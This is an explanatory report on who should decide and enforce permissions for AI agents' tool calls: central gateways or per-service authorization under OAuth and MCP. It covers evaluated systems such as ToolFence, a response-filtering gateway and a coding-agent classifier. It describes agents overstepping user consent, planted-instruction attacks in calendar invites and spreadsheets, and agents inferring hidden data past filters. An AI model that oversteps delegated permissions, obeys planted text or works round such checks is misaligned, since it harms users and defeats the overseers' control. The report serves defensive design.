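# Central or per-service policy authority for overseeing AI agents' tool use

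## What does it mean to hold policy authority over an agent's tools?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. The tools belong to services, such as a mail system, a file store, a finance database or a code repository. A tool call is an agent's request for a service to read, write, send or run something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centers its review of 89 sources on the tool call, because that is where a language model's plan takes effect outside the model. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

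Policy authority over an agent's tools is the right to decide what a permission means and whether it covers a given action. Both the overseer and the service that holds the resource have a claim to it. The overseer is the component, together with the people behind it, that monitors an agent's calls across services and can stop them. It is in a position to see the whole task, but the service and its staff usually have the knowledge of what a ledger entry or a draft document is and who should have access to it.

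### One call, five jobs

Karl McGuinness, who writes about authorization standards, illustrates the problem with a user who asks an agent to prepare the third-quarter board packet for the audit committee. The agent must at least read the quarter's figures from a finance service, draft a document in a document service, and notify the reviewers through a workflow service. The user's single request becomes separate requests to three services, each with its own rules.

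In the call to the finance service, the language model reads the user's sentence and a list of available tools, then writes a structured request that names a tool for querying financials and gives the period and the company. This request is only a proposal until the program around the model sends it on. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* prints a sample call that contains the tool's name, its arguments, a protocol version and the name of the calling program, but not the user's sentence. Unless some other mechanism supplies the user's purpose, the service has to judge the call without it.

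Five jobs come between that proposal and the figures. Someone, say the finance director, writes the rules, such as one allowing the company secretary's staff to read results for a closed quarter. Something supplies the facts, here that the user works for the company secretary and that the third quarter has closed. A policy decision point (PDP) takes the request, the rules and the facts, and returns allow or deny. A policy enforcement point (PEP) holds the call until it receives that decision, then lets the call through or blocks it. Finally, someone monitors the calls by keeping a record, comparing this call with the other two, and noticing when an agent assigned to write a board packet starts reading payroll.

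These jobs are easy to confuse, because a small finance application may look up the user, apply the rule and refuse the request in the same few lines of code. The classic description of access control also combines them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The modern arrangement splits the guard's work between two components. The enforcement component sends each request it receives to the decision component, then allows or blocks the request according to the answer, with no discretion of its own. The decision component can't block anything itself, so its decisions have no effect on requests that bypass enforcement.

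Policy authority lies mainly in writing the rules and deciding how they apply to particular cases. For example, a permission to "read financials" doesn't specify whether an agent may read draft figures that the auditors have not signed, or the figures of a subsidiary that the company is quietly trying to sell. Whoever decides those questions holds the authority, regardless of where access is enforced. Supplying the facts that the rules depend on can also carry more authority than it seems to, since the person who marks a quarter as "closed" can turn a refusal into a permission without changing any rule.

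### Tokens, scopes and the Model Context Protocol

Web services already commonly divide some of this work using OAuth, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out as an internet standard. Before OAuth, an application typically needed a person's password to fetch their photos. This gave the application access to everything the password protected, and the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other application that used it.

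OAuth has four roles. The resource owner, usually the user, grants access. The client is the application that requests access, which for an agent is the program that runs it. The authorization server checks the client, obtains the owner's approval and issues an access token. The service, which OAuth calls the resource server, checks the token and serves the request. In Hardt's example, a printing company's software gets a token for a customer's stored photos without receiving the customer's password. The board packet fits these roles slightly less well, because the company owns the figures and the user can delegate only the share of the company's authority that they hold.

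An access token specifies what its holder may do, for how long and at which service. The permitted actions are called its scope, usually written as a short label such as "files:read". Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the service looks up to find the permission. Others contain the permission in a form the service can verify, often with a signature. A lookup can involve a central party in every call, while a signed token lets the service check the permission on its own. Scopes are vague with either kind of token. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a scope like "email.send" specifies no recipient or task, so somebody still has to interpret it.

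The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application that the user runs. The host creates a separate client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server, MCP's term for the service's side. For the board packet, that means one host, three clients and three servers. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policies and handles the user's consent. The servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to "see into" one another. This is a version of least knowledge, the idea that a component should have only the information its task requires.

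The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) then adds OAuth to this arrangement. The MCP server acts as the resource server and must accept only tokens that an authorization server issued specifically for it, so the document service should reject a token issued for the finance service. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on MCP, says that the server validates tokens and does not issue them. But the specification makes authorization optional, so a server can conform to MCP without checking any tokens.

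MCP has a natural central point for policy at the host and a natural local point at each server, but it does not specify which of them finally decides what a permission means. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that one client may deal with many servers, each with a different authorization server, and that the parties must be able to tell which authority is responsible for which resource. The July 2026 revision tightened several checks for that reason.

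### Central or local, job by job

Each of the five jobs can be done centrally or by individual services, so a single system can mix the two. People discussing agent security often speak of "centralized" or "decentralized" control as though the whole system had to be one or the other.

| Job | Done centrally | Done by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The overseer's staff keep one rulebook for finance, documents and workflow | The finance department writes the rules for its own ledger |
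| Supplying facts | A company directory gives the user's role | The ledger shows whether the quarter has closed |
| Deciding | One decision point answers for all three services | The finance service runs its own decision point |
| Enforcing | A gateway, through which all calls pass, holds each one | The finance service holds the call at its own interface |
| Watching | One log joins the three calls | Each service logs the calls it receives |

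Arrangements that mix central and per-service control are common. Suppose an agent's call reaches a company gateway, which forwards the request to a decision point run by the finance department, and the decision point denies it. The gateway then blocks the call, so enforcement is central even though finance keeps all of its authority.

A related arrangement exists in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents that Surapani and colleagues analyse from its documentation. Each function that carries out a tool's work has a rule attached to it, admitting a particular agent's role, and Amazon's general permission system evaluates every call. The rule stays with the resource while the evaluation happens in a common system. (The human on whose behalf the agent acts appears nowhere in the decision.)

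The reverse, where enforcement is local and much of the authority is central, is just as common in OAuth. Hardt allows the authorization server to be the same machine as the service or a separate one, and to issue tokens for many services. So a company can have one authorization server whose administrators decide which agents may read financial data, while the finance service only rejects calls that lack the right token. An organisation that says it has put a gateway in front of its agents has therefore explained where calls are checked, but has said very little about who decides what the permissions mean.

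### Two principles, and why agents strain them

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them appear in nearly all later writing on agent permissions.

Complete mediation is the rule that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are suspicious of reusing the result of an earlier check for speed, because if somebody's authority changes, the system has to update every saved result.

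Least privilege means that each program and user should work with only the permissions needed for the job. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when a question arises about misuse.

Neither principle specifies who should do the checking. Complete mediation favours central authority because, according to the paper, it forces a system-wide view of access control. Least common mechanism, a less famous principle on the same list, favours per-service authority. The principle is to keep shared machinery to a minimum, because anything all users depend on has to satisfy all of them, and any shared part can become a path for information to leak between them.

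Both principles are easier to apply when somebody can say beforehand what a program will do. In conventional software, the developer fixes the sequence of calls in the code, and an administrator can work out a list of permissions from that. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that agents break this assumption because they choose the sequence at run time. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records itself or use a hosted service, which discloses the records to another party. Similarly, an agent asked to "prepare the board packet" could draw its own charts or upload unpublished results to an outside charting site. The smallest sufficient set of permissions differs between the two plans, and when the user types the request, nobody knows which plan the agent will choose.

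Approvals can also become outdated. A notice to a reviewer may wait in a queue while that reviewer leaves the audit committee, and a check made when the agent queued the message would miss the change. The old warning about relying on remembered check results also applies to agents, whose tasks can run for hours or days.

A harder problem is that text can steer an agent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that has the standing to authorise one. Figures in a spreadsheet can inform the board packet, but a line in the same spreadsheet asking the reader to copy everything to an outside address has no standing to authorise that, and the model receives both as text. Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information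 to an external address. The assistant then proposes to look up the salary and send an email. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority for a party that lacks it. An enforcement point refuses both calls because they fall outside what the user delegated and arose from untrusted text. It does not have to recognise the invitation as an attack.

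That refusal depends on where the check is placed. An enforcement point at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Unless the request carries some record of its history, the service must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check beside the agent's planner can trace the request back to the invitation, but a helper agent that reaches the mail tool by another route bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues generalise that a check has more context but less power to block the closer it is to the model and the further it is from the resource. The case is a thought experiment and gives no evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but the trade-off follows from what each component can observe, and it is the main reason that the placement of authority is a real choice. Surapani and colleagues also argue that instructions to the model cannot serve as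 an enforcement point, because a model follows them only with some probability.

### Three designs

Under one arrangement, the overseer interprets permissions for all the services. It keeps the rules for finance, documents and workflow together and decides each tool call in light of the whole task, and the services accept its decisions. For the board packet, it could notice that the agent is about to send the reviewers figures that only the finance team should see, but it would need to understand the finance service well enough to know that those figures are restricted.

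Alternatively, each service decides how its own resources may be used, and the overseer defers to it. The overseer can still watch the agent and halt it if it misbehaves, but it does not overrule the finance service on who may read unaudited quarterly results. The service making the decision has the details of the data, but it may have no record of what the agent did at the other two services a minute earlier.

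In the remaining design, the permission travels with the request. The user's approval becomes a credential that might allow read-only access to Example Corp's data for the third quarter of 2026 until Friday. If the agent hands part of the work to a helper agent, it passes on a version that can be narrower than the original but never wider, a property known as attenuation. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished list-oriented systems, in which each object has a list of the people who may use it, from ticket-oriented ones, in which each user holds unforgeable tickets. With tickets, the service doesn't have to keep a list of every agent and helper that might call. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the first ticket, and the finance service still has to interpret it.

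## How does a central overseer decide whether a tool call is allowed?

A central overseer usually works through a gateway that holds each tool call until the overseer allows or denies it. The agent preparing the board packet connects to the company's gateway instead of directly to the finance service. The gateway offers it the tools of the finance, document and workflow services together.

### The finance query, step by step

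The gateway first identifies both the user and the agent making the call, because a user who is allowed to read payroll has not necessarily agreed to let an agent drafting a board packet read it. Both identities should come from the access token or the platform that runs the agent, never from the call's arguments, because the model writes those and could name an agent with broader permissions. Some companies also use enterprise-managed authorization, in which the company's identity provider controls which servers the agent may connect to.

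The agent then requests a list of tools, and the gateway leaves out those that this user and agent are never allowed to use. The model receives a tool for querying financials but none for changing salaries. This keeps the model's context short but doesn't secure anything by itself. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) of the data company Redpanda point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent can still call a tool that is missing from the list, so the check has to happen when the agent makes the call.

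When the call arrives, the gateway reads the tool's name and its arguments, here the company and the period. It has to translate them into the terms the rules use, such as an action on a resource. Millstone and colleagues call the component that does this a connector. If the connector ignores an argument of the finance tool that selects draft figures, no rule can treat drafts differently from final results.

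The gateway sends the translated request to the decision point. If the decision point allows the call, the gateway forwards it using its own credential for the finance service. The agent never holds that credential, so it can't bypass the gateway, but anyone who stole the gateway's credentials would gain broad access. If the decision point denies the call, the agent receives an error and the finance service never receives the call. Either way, the gateway records the user, the agent, the tool, the arguments and the decision in the same log as the document and workflow calls.

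### A rule and two calls

Cedar is a policy language that Amazon designed for decisions like this one. The finance director's rule from the board-packet example might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"company-secretary-staff",
  action == Action::"query_financials",
  resource == Ledger::"example-corp"
)
when {
  context.agent == "board-packet-agent" &&
  context.quarterClosed
};
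```

Cedar denies every request that no permit rule matches, and a matching forbid rule overrides any permit. Suppose Alice, who works for the company secretary, has asked for the board packet, and the agent requests the third quarter of 2026. The company directory lists Alice in the right group, and the action, ledger and agent all match the permit rule. The ledger also shows that the quarter has closed, so Cedar allows the request.

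The agent then looks for a more recent comparison and requests the fourth quarter, which is still open. The request meets every condition except the last, so the rule doesn't apply. No other rule permits the call, so the overseer denies it. The finance director did not have to foresee this request or write a rule against it, and a call to a payroll tool would fail in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the facts that reach the decision point. If the gateway doesn't supply the state of the quarter, Cedar skips the permit rule because it can't evaluate it, and the call is safely denied. But Cedar also skips a forbid rule that it can't evaluate, and another permit rule can then allow a call that the forbid rule's author meant to stop.

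Amazon's AgentCore Policy is a commercial version of this arrangement. According to Millstone and colleagues, it maps the tools behind a gateway to Cedar actions but, as documented, does not filter the records a service returns.

### A standard form for the question

A company may buy its gateway from one vendor and its decision point from another, so the two need a common format. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026) define one in *Authorization API 1.0*, usually called AuthZEN after the working group that produced it at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. The foundation approved the specification in January, with 81 votes in favour, one against and 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

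An AuthZEN request has a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For the finance query it could be:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action":   {"name": "query_financials"},
  "resource": {"type": "ledger", "id": "example-corp"},
  "context":  {"agent": "board-packet-agent",
               "period": "2026-Q3", "quarterClosed": true}
}
```

The overseer returns a decision of true or false, which can include further context, such as a reason for the refusal or an instruction to make the user log in again with a stronger method. The enforcement point often has to send all the relevant facts with the request because, as Gazitt and colleagues note, many decision systems keep no state. A gateway can also send several requests together, or search for the actions a given user is allowed to take, which would help it filter the tool list.

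AuthZEN doesn't prescribe a policy language, and it treats any program that sends a request as an enforcement point. Either the gateway or the finance service could send the request above. The decision point that answers could belong to the overseer or to the finance department, so adopting AuthZEN doesn't settle who holds policy authority.

The standard also doesn't specify how to turn an MCP tool call into those four parts. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft known as COAZ, proposes a standard mapping from a tool's definition and arguments to the request. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a call to a tool named get_customer becomes a request whose resource is the customer number in the call's arguments and whose context identifies the agent from its token. A mapping for the finance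 query would pick out the company and the period in the same way. Cerbos, which sells authorization software and whose co-founder Olivier co-wrote the draft, adds in its blog post *MCP authorization standards* that a refusal returns as a protocol error, so the tool cannot run. If the refusal were only a warning, the client could still proceed with the call.

The working group has found it hard to settle what the gateway should check. A message in the OpenID AuthZEN mailing list's *Updated COAZ proposal* thread gives the example of a tool that fetches files. The gateway could check whether the user may call that tool with a certain file path, or whether the user may read that file. The overseer's staff can write rules about tools from the tool list. Rules about files also apply when a person opens the same file in a browser, but they require someone who knows which files each tool accesses,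 usually the service's staff.

Some actions need approval before they can go ahead. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has approved a second working draft for this case, in which the decision point signals what is missing and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. In the Foundation's example, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a set limit, a manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the decision point then evaluates the request again with the approval as an additional fact. The approval does not override the rules.

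### One vocabulary for many tools

The best argument for central authority is that the overseer can write a rule once and apply it to every service. Dunkel (2026) makes this argument in *DADL*, which describes a file format for connecting agents to web services. A company writes one file for each service, a single shared server interprets all the files, and each tool can have one of four access levels.

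| Level | Meaning in DADL | A possible board-packet tool |
|---|---|---|
| read | Retrieves data, with no side effects | Query the quarter's results |
| write | Creates or updates something | Create the draft packet |
| admin | Privileged operation | Change who may open the packet's folder |
| dangerous | Destructive or irreversible operation | Delete the archived ledger |

Dunkel argues that an organisation can review ten tools one at a time, but not fifteen hundred. The four levels let it govern the whole catalogue with a few policies about roles. For instance, all employees may use read tools, engineers may also use write tools, and on-call staff may use dangerous tools during an incident. These policies apply to a new tool as soon as its file joins the library. Companies can also add their own labels, such as one for personal data, and write one policy that covers every tool with that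 label.

Dunkel measured how much of a model's context tool descriptions take up. Descriptions of all 1,833 tools in a public registry covering 20 services would take up about 142,000 tokens. With DADL's method, the model searches for tools and then writes a short program that calls them, which takes up a fixed amount of context, about 1,000 tokens. Dunkel did not test whether people label tools correctly, or whether review by role lets through fewer bad calls than review by tool.

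The argument about scale is sound as far as it goes, since nobody will review fifteen hundred tools individually and review them again as they change. But as the board packet shows, the four levels don't record how sensitive the data is. The tools that fetch unpublished quarterly results and the canteen menu are both labelled "read", so a policy that lets every employee use read tools would open both. The company can add a label for unpublished results, but then somebody in finance has to decide which tools get it. Because coverage is automatic, a mislabelled tool also receives the wrong permissions on its first day, with no further review. Dunkel says that the label enforces nothing by itself. He also declines to guess a level when a tool has none, because the type of web request is a poor guide, and a request that looks like a simple read might reset a cache.

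A central overseer can avoid some of this relabelling by building on the permissions that people already have. *Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei (2026), takes this approach. Small enforcement clients consult a central Agent Controller Engine before each action. The engine stores users, agents, resources and delegations as a graph. An agent may view a document only if it has an active session in a scope that covers the document and a chain of delegations connects the agent to someone who may view it. If that person loses access to the document, every agent that relied on their permission loses access too.

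In their example, a planning agent delegates document reading to one helper and code changes to another. A malicious document can influence what the reading helper tries to do, but it can't give that helper the right to change code. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated conditions, their additions never change what people may do and never give an agent access without a human permission behind it. In their tests on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds on a laptop. In the largest case, the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents in the graph. They didn't test the system against attacks. A company that used it for the board packet would also have to copy the permissions of all three services into one graph and keep those copies up to date.

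### Overseers that interpret the request with a language model

None of the rules so far depend on what Alice asked for. The Cedar rule lets the board-packet agent read any closed quarter, including one from 2019 that has nothing to do with her request. Administrators can't write a rule for every request in advance, so several systems use a language model to work out what the user's words permit.

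A central overseer can turn the user's request into rules before the agent starts. Progent, an early system of this sort, checks whether newly generated rules narrow the agent's privileges, according to Millstone and colleagues. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) describe a more detailed design in *ToolFence*. A language model receives only the user's authenticated request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed. It doesn't see files, web pages or tool outputs, so an attacker can't change the rules by planting text there. The model produces a set of permissions, each specifying a tool, its allowed effect, a maximum number of uses and a required source for each sensitive argument. Ordinary code then compares every call with these permissions.

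For the board packet, the period would have to be the third quarter because Alice typed it, and the reviewers' addresses would have to come from the workflow service's list of committee members. If a line in a spreadsheet leads the agent to notify someone else, a check on the tool's name would still pass because the tool is permitted. ToolFence refuses the call because the address didn't come from that list.

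When the agent needs a step that the rules left out, a separate model reviews the proposal and can add a permission. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B under attack, agents completed 44.3% of tasks with the reviewer and 35.8% without it. The checks on where arguments come from provided most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

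ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on agents running Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. Completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions over many records and steps, and 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a harmful step look necessary for the job, and the reviewing model then approves a permission that is too broad. In another test, every remaining error came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, which no check on the origin of a value can catch.

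The alternative is to have a model judge each call as it comes. When Li and colleagues tested this for comparison, it let through slightly more attacks than ToolFence (7.0% versus 5.1%) and roughly doubled the running time. Even so, this approach has the largest deployment. The AI company Anthropic uses it in Claude Code, a coding agent that originally required users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them.

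In the replacement, called auto mode, plainly safe actions such as reading files run without review, and a classifier built on a Claude model judges the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and they removed tool outputs because these can contain planted instructions. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reviews them with step-by-step reasoning.

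Anthropic reported these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure matters most for everyday use, but it is based on only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

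In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The same difficulty would arise with the board packet. Any competent overseer can tell that emailing unpublished results is risky, but it is much harder to tell whether a request to prepare a packet "for the audit committee" includes permission to send it to them.

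People do not appear to be better at this job, at least when they do it hundreds of times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their usual approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the gap is very large. If a central classifier would replace someone who has been approving requests for hours, comparing it with an attentive reviewer would be a mistake.

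The same post offers evidence on how much an overseer needs to know. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic's engineers responded mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks.

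### Controlling what comes back

A gateway that only allows or blocks calls also can't filter what an allowed call returns. A legitimate call to the finance service may return a table of results with a column the agent doesn't need, such as notes about a pending lawsuit. Once the table reaches the model, those notes can turn up in the packet.

Millstone and colleagues built a gateway that acts on both the request and the response. It can allow, deny or hold a call, narrow the query before forwarding it, and remove records, fields or pieces of text from the answer. The person responsible for the data sets the gateway's limit on what any agent may receive, and the team that runs a particular agent can only tighten that limit. In the board-packet case, the finance director would set the limit, and the company secretary's staff could restrict their agent further but could not give it the lawsuit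 notes.

The experiment used 71 tasks on imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the tasks in various configurations, totaling 3,621 trials. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change took effect.

With six data-handling rules in the agent's prompt and no gateway controls, 57.6% of trials failed, and adding the controls cut this to 0.2%. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The prompt rules alone reduced exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without them.

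A further test with one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added the controls in stages. Blocking calls, narrowing queries and filtering out whole records protected 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, hiding individual values and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. A decision point that returned only true or false would therefore have left more than half of these trials unprotected.

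With the gateway in place, the share of trials in which the agent did what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of this drop was intended, since 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. But agents also completed only 71.7% of the trials on tasks where the gateway was supposed to trim the exchange and let it through. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, far too few to show how often such a gateway would obstruct ordinary work. The rate of completion without any leak or forbidden effect rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, although another language model judged which tasks were complete.

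A few secrets still leaked. In four trials the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another it searched the hidden field with increasingly narrow terms, each search permissible by itself, and inferred the field's contents from the number of matching rows.

This kind of control also requires detailed knowledge of every service. To remove the column of lawsuit notes, the gateway needs a description of what the finance tool returns, and most tools don't supply one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of the 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared their output format. For the other tools, someone who understands the service has to write the description and update it whenever the service changes.

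## How does a tool call get decided when each service keeps its own authority?

When each service keeps its own authority, the agent connects directly to the service it needs, such as the finance service. That service, or an authorization server it specifies, decides what the agent may do there. This leaves the decisions with the finance department, where the people who know the service well enough to configure a central gateway for it usually work.

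MCP's authorization rules follow this pattern, and they matter because developers use the protocol widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

### From a refused call to a working token

In the July 2026 revision, the exchange begins with a failure. The agent's client sends the finance query without a token, and the finance server refuses it with the web's standard "unauthorized" response, number 401. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, this is correct behaviour, because the client has no way to guess where it should get a token. The refusal includes a link to a short document about the finance server, and it should also name the scope that the call needs, such as "financials.read". The rest of the exchange goes as follows:

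1. The client fetches the document, which names the authorization server responsible for the finance service. It then looks up that server's addresses and records its name.
2. The client identifies itself, preferably by giving the address of a public document that describes it.
3. The client opens Alice's browser at the authorization server with a request that names the scope and the finance server. Alice logs in and approves.
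4. The authorization server sends the browser back with a one-time code and should attach its own name. If that name differs from the one the client recorded, the client stops.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and names the finance server again. It also has to present a secret that matches a fingerprint it sent in step 3, so a thief who intercepted the code could not use it.
6. The client repeats the query with the token. The finance server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for the finance server in particular, then runs the query.

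The client attaches the token to every later call as well. Suppose the agent now requests the draft figures for the fourth quarter, which finance protects with a separate scope. The finance server refuses with a different response, 403, and lists the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, and Alice may have to approve again. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this step-up authorization. The client should give up after a few attempts, and the server should list all the missing scopes at once so that the user isn't prompted repeatedly.

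During a step-up, the client requests its earlier scopes together with the new one so that the agent doesn't lose a permission it still needs. But the exchange has no step for giving a scope back, so near the end of a long task the agent may hold a token covering every permission it has needed.

### How the rules developed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, mostly connected programs on a single computer and required no authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later revisions changed this. The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth for connections over the web. The June 2025 revision added a document that names a service's authorization server and required each MCP server to accept only tokens issued for it. The November 2025 revision made self-description the preferred way for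 a client to identify itself.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new requirements in the July 2026 revision. Clients must compare the authorization server's name, when present, with the one they recorded (step 4 above), and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, an older method that let a program register itself with an authorization server on the spot. Tabata notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth.

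These revisions make it much clearer who is responsible for a resource, but the specification doesn't determine which scope a tool requires or which arguments are acceptable. It lets the required scope depend on the arguments, so finance can treat drafts differently from final results, but a server can also accept one scope for all its tools. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) counts this among MCP's authorization failures and states that an agent, once authenticated, gains access to every tool on a server. That claim is accurate for any server whose developers added no checks of their own, but it is too strong as a description of the protocol.

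### Two ways to authorize one exact action

Even a sensible scope can allow more access than a task needs. "financials.read" covers every company and every quarter in the ledger, but the board packet needs only one quarter for one company. Finance can narrow the permission either in the token or when the call is made.

To narrow the token, the client can use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces the short scope label with a structured description of the action. MCP doesn't list it among the standards it builds on, so the client and the authorization server both have to add support for it. A request to read Example Corp's third-quarter results might contain:

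```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "financial_results",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "company": "example-corp",
  "period": "2026-Q3"
}]
```

Finance defines the type and its fields. The authorization server compares the description with what Alice is allowed to do, shows it to her for approval, and issues a token containing it. When the call arrives, the finance server checks the token against the arguments. It would refuse a query for the second quarter without consulting anyone. However, the authorization server has to interpret the description well enough to evaluate it. That is easy if finance runs the authorization server and much harder for a general company login system.

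The other way is to leave the agent with its ordinary token and have the finance server consult its own decision point about each call. It can use the same AuthZEN format as a gateway:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action":   {"name": "read"},
  "resource": {"type": "financial_results",
               "id": "example-corp/2026-Q3",
               "properties": {"closed": true,
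                              "auditorsSigned": true,
                              "restricted": false}},
  "context":  {"agent": "board-packet-agent"}
}
```

Alice's identity comes from the token, and the company and period come from the call. The three properties come from the ledger itself at that moment. If the decision is true, the finance server runs the query.

| | Token for one action | Decision at the call |
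|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The authorization server, before the call | Finance's decision point, during the call |
| What the agent holds afterwards | A token for the same read, until it expires | Only the general token it already had |
| If Alice loses access in between | The token may still work | The call fails |
| Whether another system can verify the permission | Yes, from the token | Only by asking finance |
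| Main cost | A new token for each new kind of action | An evaluation for every call |

A token for one exact action normally allows that action any number of times until it expires. Unless the authorization server ties the token to a key that only the client holds, a thief could use it too, but only to get the third-quarter results. When the decision is made at the call, the agent gains no new permission that anyone could steal. But a thief who stole its general token could request anything that finance's rules let Alice's agent read.

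The bigger difference is timing. Suppose Alice approves the query on Monday, finance restricts Example Corp's figures on Tuesday because of a merger, and the agent makes the call on Wednesday. A finance server that only verifies the token will hand over the figures, while a decision point that reads the ledger on Wednesday will refuse the call. The finance server could check with the authorization server on every call, but it would then lose the main advantage of a token it can verify by itself.

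The same difference appears when an action needs a manager's approval. With tokens, the authorization server withholds the token until the manager answers, and the agent then carries the result of the approval. Under a draft extension to MCP, the agent would hold only a reference to the pending request, as it does in the OpenID Foundation's approval draft, and the finance server would make a new decision.

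One proposal mixes the two. The finance server refuses the call and returns an exact description of the transaction, which the client exchanges at the authorization server for a token limited to that transaction. This saves the client from having to compose the description correctly, but adds another round trip. So far it is one person's proposal, with no established practice behind it.

A company can use different methods for different tool calls. Tokens work better when a permission must pass through several systems, or when the last system can't reach a decision point. For the board packet, I expect finance to want a fresh decision on unpublished results, but an ordinary scope is probably enough to create a draft document.

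### The case for local authority

Finance staff know what their operations mean. At a company whose financial year ends in June, "Q3 2026" refers to January to March, and a gateway that treats it as a calendar quarter would give access to the wrong months. The staff also know which subsidiary is up for sale and which figures they are about to restate.

The finance service also has the current state of its data. To apply the overseer's rule about closed quarters, the gateway needed the quarter's status from the ledger, and a copy that is a few hours old can be wrong on the day the quarter closes. A decision point beside the ledger doesn't need a copy because it can read the status directly.

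The strongest reason to check calls at the service is that the check covers calls that never passed through a gateway, such as calls from a developer's script or from an agent another department set up. Zhou and colleagues found an MCP server with no authentication in front of a customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A gateway in front of the company's own agents would not have stopped an outsider who connected directly.

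### Three approvals for one packet

Alice made a single request, but she may face three consent screens, one each for finance, documents and workflow, and further prompts whenever the agent needs a larger scope. Each screen covers only one service's part of the job, so none shows her that the agent will read unpublished results and then send a notice to a list of people.

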